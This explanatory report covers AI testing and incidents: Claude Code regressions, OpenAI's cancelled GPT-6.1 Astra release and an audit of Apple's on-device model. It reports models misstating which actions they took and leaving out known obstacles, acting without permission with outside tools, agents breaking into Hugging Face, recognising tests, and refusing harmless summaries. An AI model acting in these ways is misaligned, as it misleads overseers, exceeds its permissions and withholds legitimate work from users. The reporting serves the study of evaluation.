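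On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. It restored the old default on 7 April.

The second cause was a programming error. A change on 26 March was meant to make Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code deleted reasoning at every later turn as well, so the model repeatedly lost the record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the error harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week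 to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later used two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

The third cause was a line in Claude Code's system prompt, which Anthropic added because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. It instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the line went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

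The investigation began after complaints, weeks before this line was added to the system prompt. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with this line in place. The engineers removed it on 20 April, four days after adding it.

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many it ran, and the more it ran, the more likely it was that at least one would show a drop by chance. If it ran 20, and random variation alone had a 2.3% chance of producing a drop this large on any one of them, the chance of at least one such drop would be 37%. The chance that two models would both show it on the same evaluation would be only about 1%, if their errors are independent. The agreement between the two models is therefore the best reason to think the effect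 is real. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so its effect in a different prompt may not be 3%.

Of these incidents, this one is the closest to an oversensitivity bug. The user's request was the same with and without the extra line, and a program that works is correct however much the model writes about it. The drop is also similar in size to some of the drops that typos and extra spaces caused for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*.

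But the line asked the model to write less, so it wasn't a harmless rewording. Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so any instruction to write less might have lowered the quality of its code. A tester could check whether the wording mattered by phrasing the same limit in several ways. If every version lowered the score equally, the limit itself would be the cause, but if only some did, the model would be oversensitive to the phrasing. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

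A better test could have caught the fault, since the broader evaluations did. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will also release riskier changes gradually.

InfoQ (2026) reports that one dissatisfied user found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic's announcement. Others complained that Claude Code often hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, which they could see only in detailed logs. These Reddit comments are weak evidence, but a tester who assumes that Opus does all the work in Claude Code may be testing the wrong combination of models.

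### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains the decision, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous model about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Some of this may have come from the same change that made it more useful. *OpenAI delays latest model over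 security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI was already measuring the behaviour that went wrong. In 2025, the company had tests for deception but used them mostly to track progress, not to stop releases. After the flattery incident, it promised to treat deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in early September 2026, includes tests of whether the model deceives users about its coding work or when its search tool is broken. OpenAI had also tightened its alignment training and thresholds that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

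Because the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, there are only test results to go on, and nobody can check how accurate they were. The model might have deceived ChatGPT users more often than the tests suggested, or hardly at all. When a faulty model is released, its users eventually provide the evidence needed to check.

Developers sometimes release a model despite a bad test result. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's summary, according to which the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault resembles one of the two that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Blocker Deception", so by then OpenAI could catch this type of fault, but it still had to decide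 how much of it was acceptable.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and argues that a model with the same scores as its predecessor may therefore be worse.

### An outside audit of Apple's on-device model

Companies usually write their own incident reports, after something has gone wrong. An independent audit can look for faults that nobody has complained about. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on Apple's devices. They tested the version that outside developers can build into their apps. Apple publishes benchmark results for a different version, which has an extra component specialised for particular tasks and isn't available to developers. As with Claude Code, good results for one configuration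 may not apply to the one people use.

The researchers asked 110 questions based on false premises, such as ones about things that don't exist. They also asked for summaries of 310 harmless texts, including emails and news. They gave the same inputs to three openly available models of similar size.

| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently answered a false-premise question | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
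| Refused to summarise a harmless text | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gave a summary that the text supported | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

Apple's model wrote the most accurate summaries but refused nearly a fifth of the texts, even in a mode Apple provides to make it more permissive. It rarely refused ordinary factual questions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the other three models ran on a hosted service rather than on a device.

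The model's stated confidence didn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When asked how sure it was of its answers to factual questions, it gave an average rating of 98.8 out of 100, and its ratings were no higher when it was right. Pandey and colleagues also trained a program to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones by 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. The program rated a random right answer above a random wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so these features would have given a user almost no help either.

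Asking the same question five times worked much better. When the app showed an answer only if the five attempts agreed closely enough, confident answers to false-premise questions fell from 75.0% to 2.6% on a subset of 76 questions. On 103 factual questions, the share of shown answers that were right rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the app answered only 28.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, and right answers fell from 44 to 24.

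This audit doesn't measure oversensitivity, because the researchers repeated each question in the same words. Confident answers to unanswerable questions are closer to overstability, like the BERT model's answer about Robert Oppenheimer, but the researchers didn't compare them with answers to a valid version of each question.

App developers could use the published questions to check the model before releasing an app. The researchers didn't record which version of the model they tested, so it's unclear from the audit when the faults began or whether they are still there. The researchers also didn't measure how often users ask questions with false premises.

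### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Incidents prove that a fault can pass a developer's tests, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. If we count one of the five as a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of these updates runs from about 0.5% to 72%. This count assumes that the other four had no serious faults, but we know only that OpenAI didn't report any comparable ones.

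Public reporting also makes testing look less effective than it is. Suppose a company makes 24 faulty changes in a year and its tests stop 20 of them, or 83%. Outsiders will hear about the four that reached users, and perhaps about one that the tests stopped, so they may conclude that the tests catch only 20%. Zeff calls the GPT-6.1 Astra decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons, but companies have little reason to announce the ordinary faults that they find and fix in time.

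Incident reports also miss faults that reach users without anyone noticing. The faults in GPT-4o and Claude affected many people soon after a change, and those people could compare the product with the earlier version. Even so, Anthropic twice had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Users may notice even less in automated work, where a drop in quality can go undetected until three tasks later, according to a commenter quoted by InfoQ.

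Oversensitivity bugs are especially unlikely to be reported as incidents. Such a bug may have been in the model since its first release, so users see no sudden decline. It may affect only people who use a particular phrasing, and most of them will never try another. Those who rephrase and get a better answer may think their first question was unclear and report nothing. The lack of a well-documented incident caused purely by a harmless rewording is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare in use.
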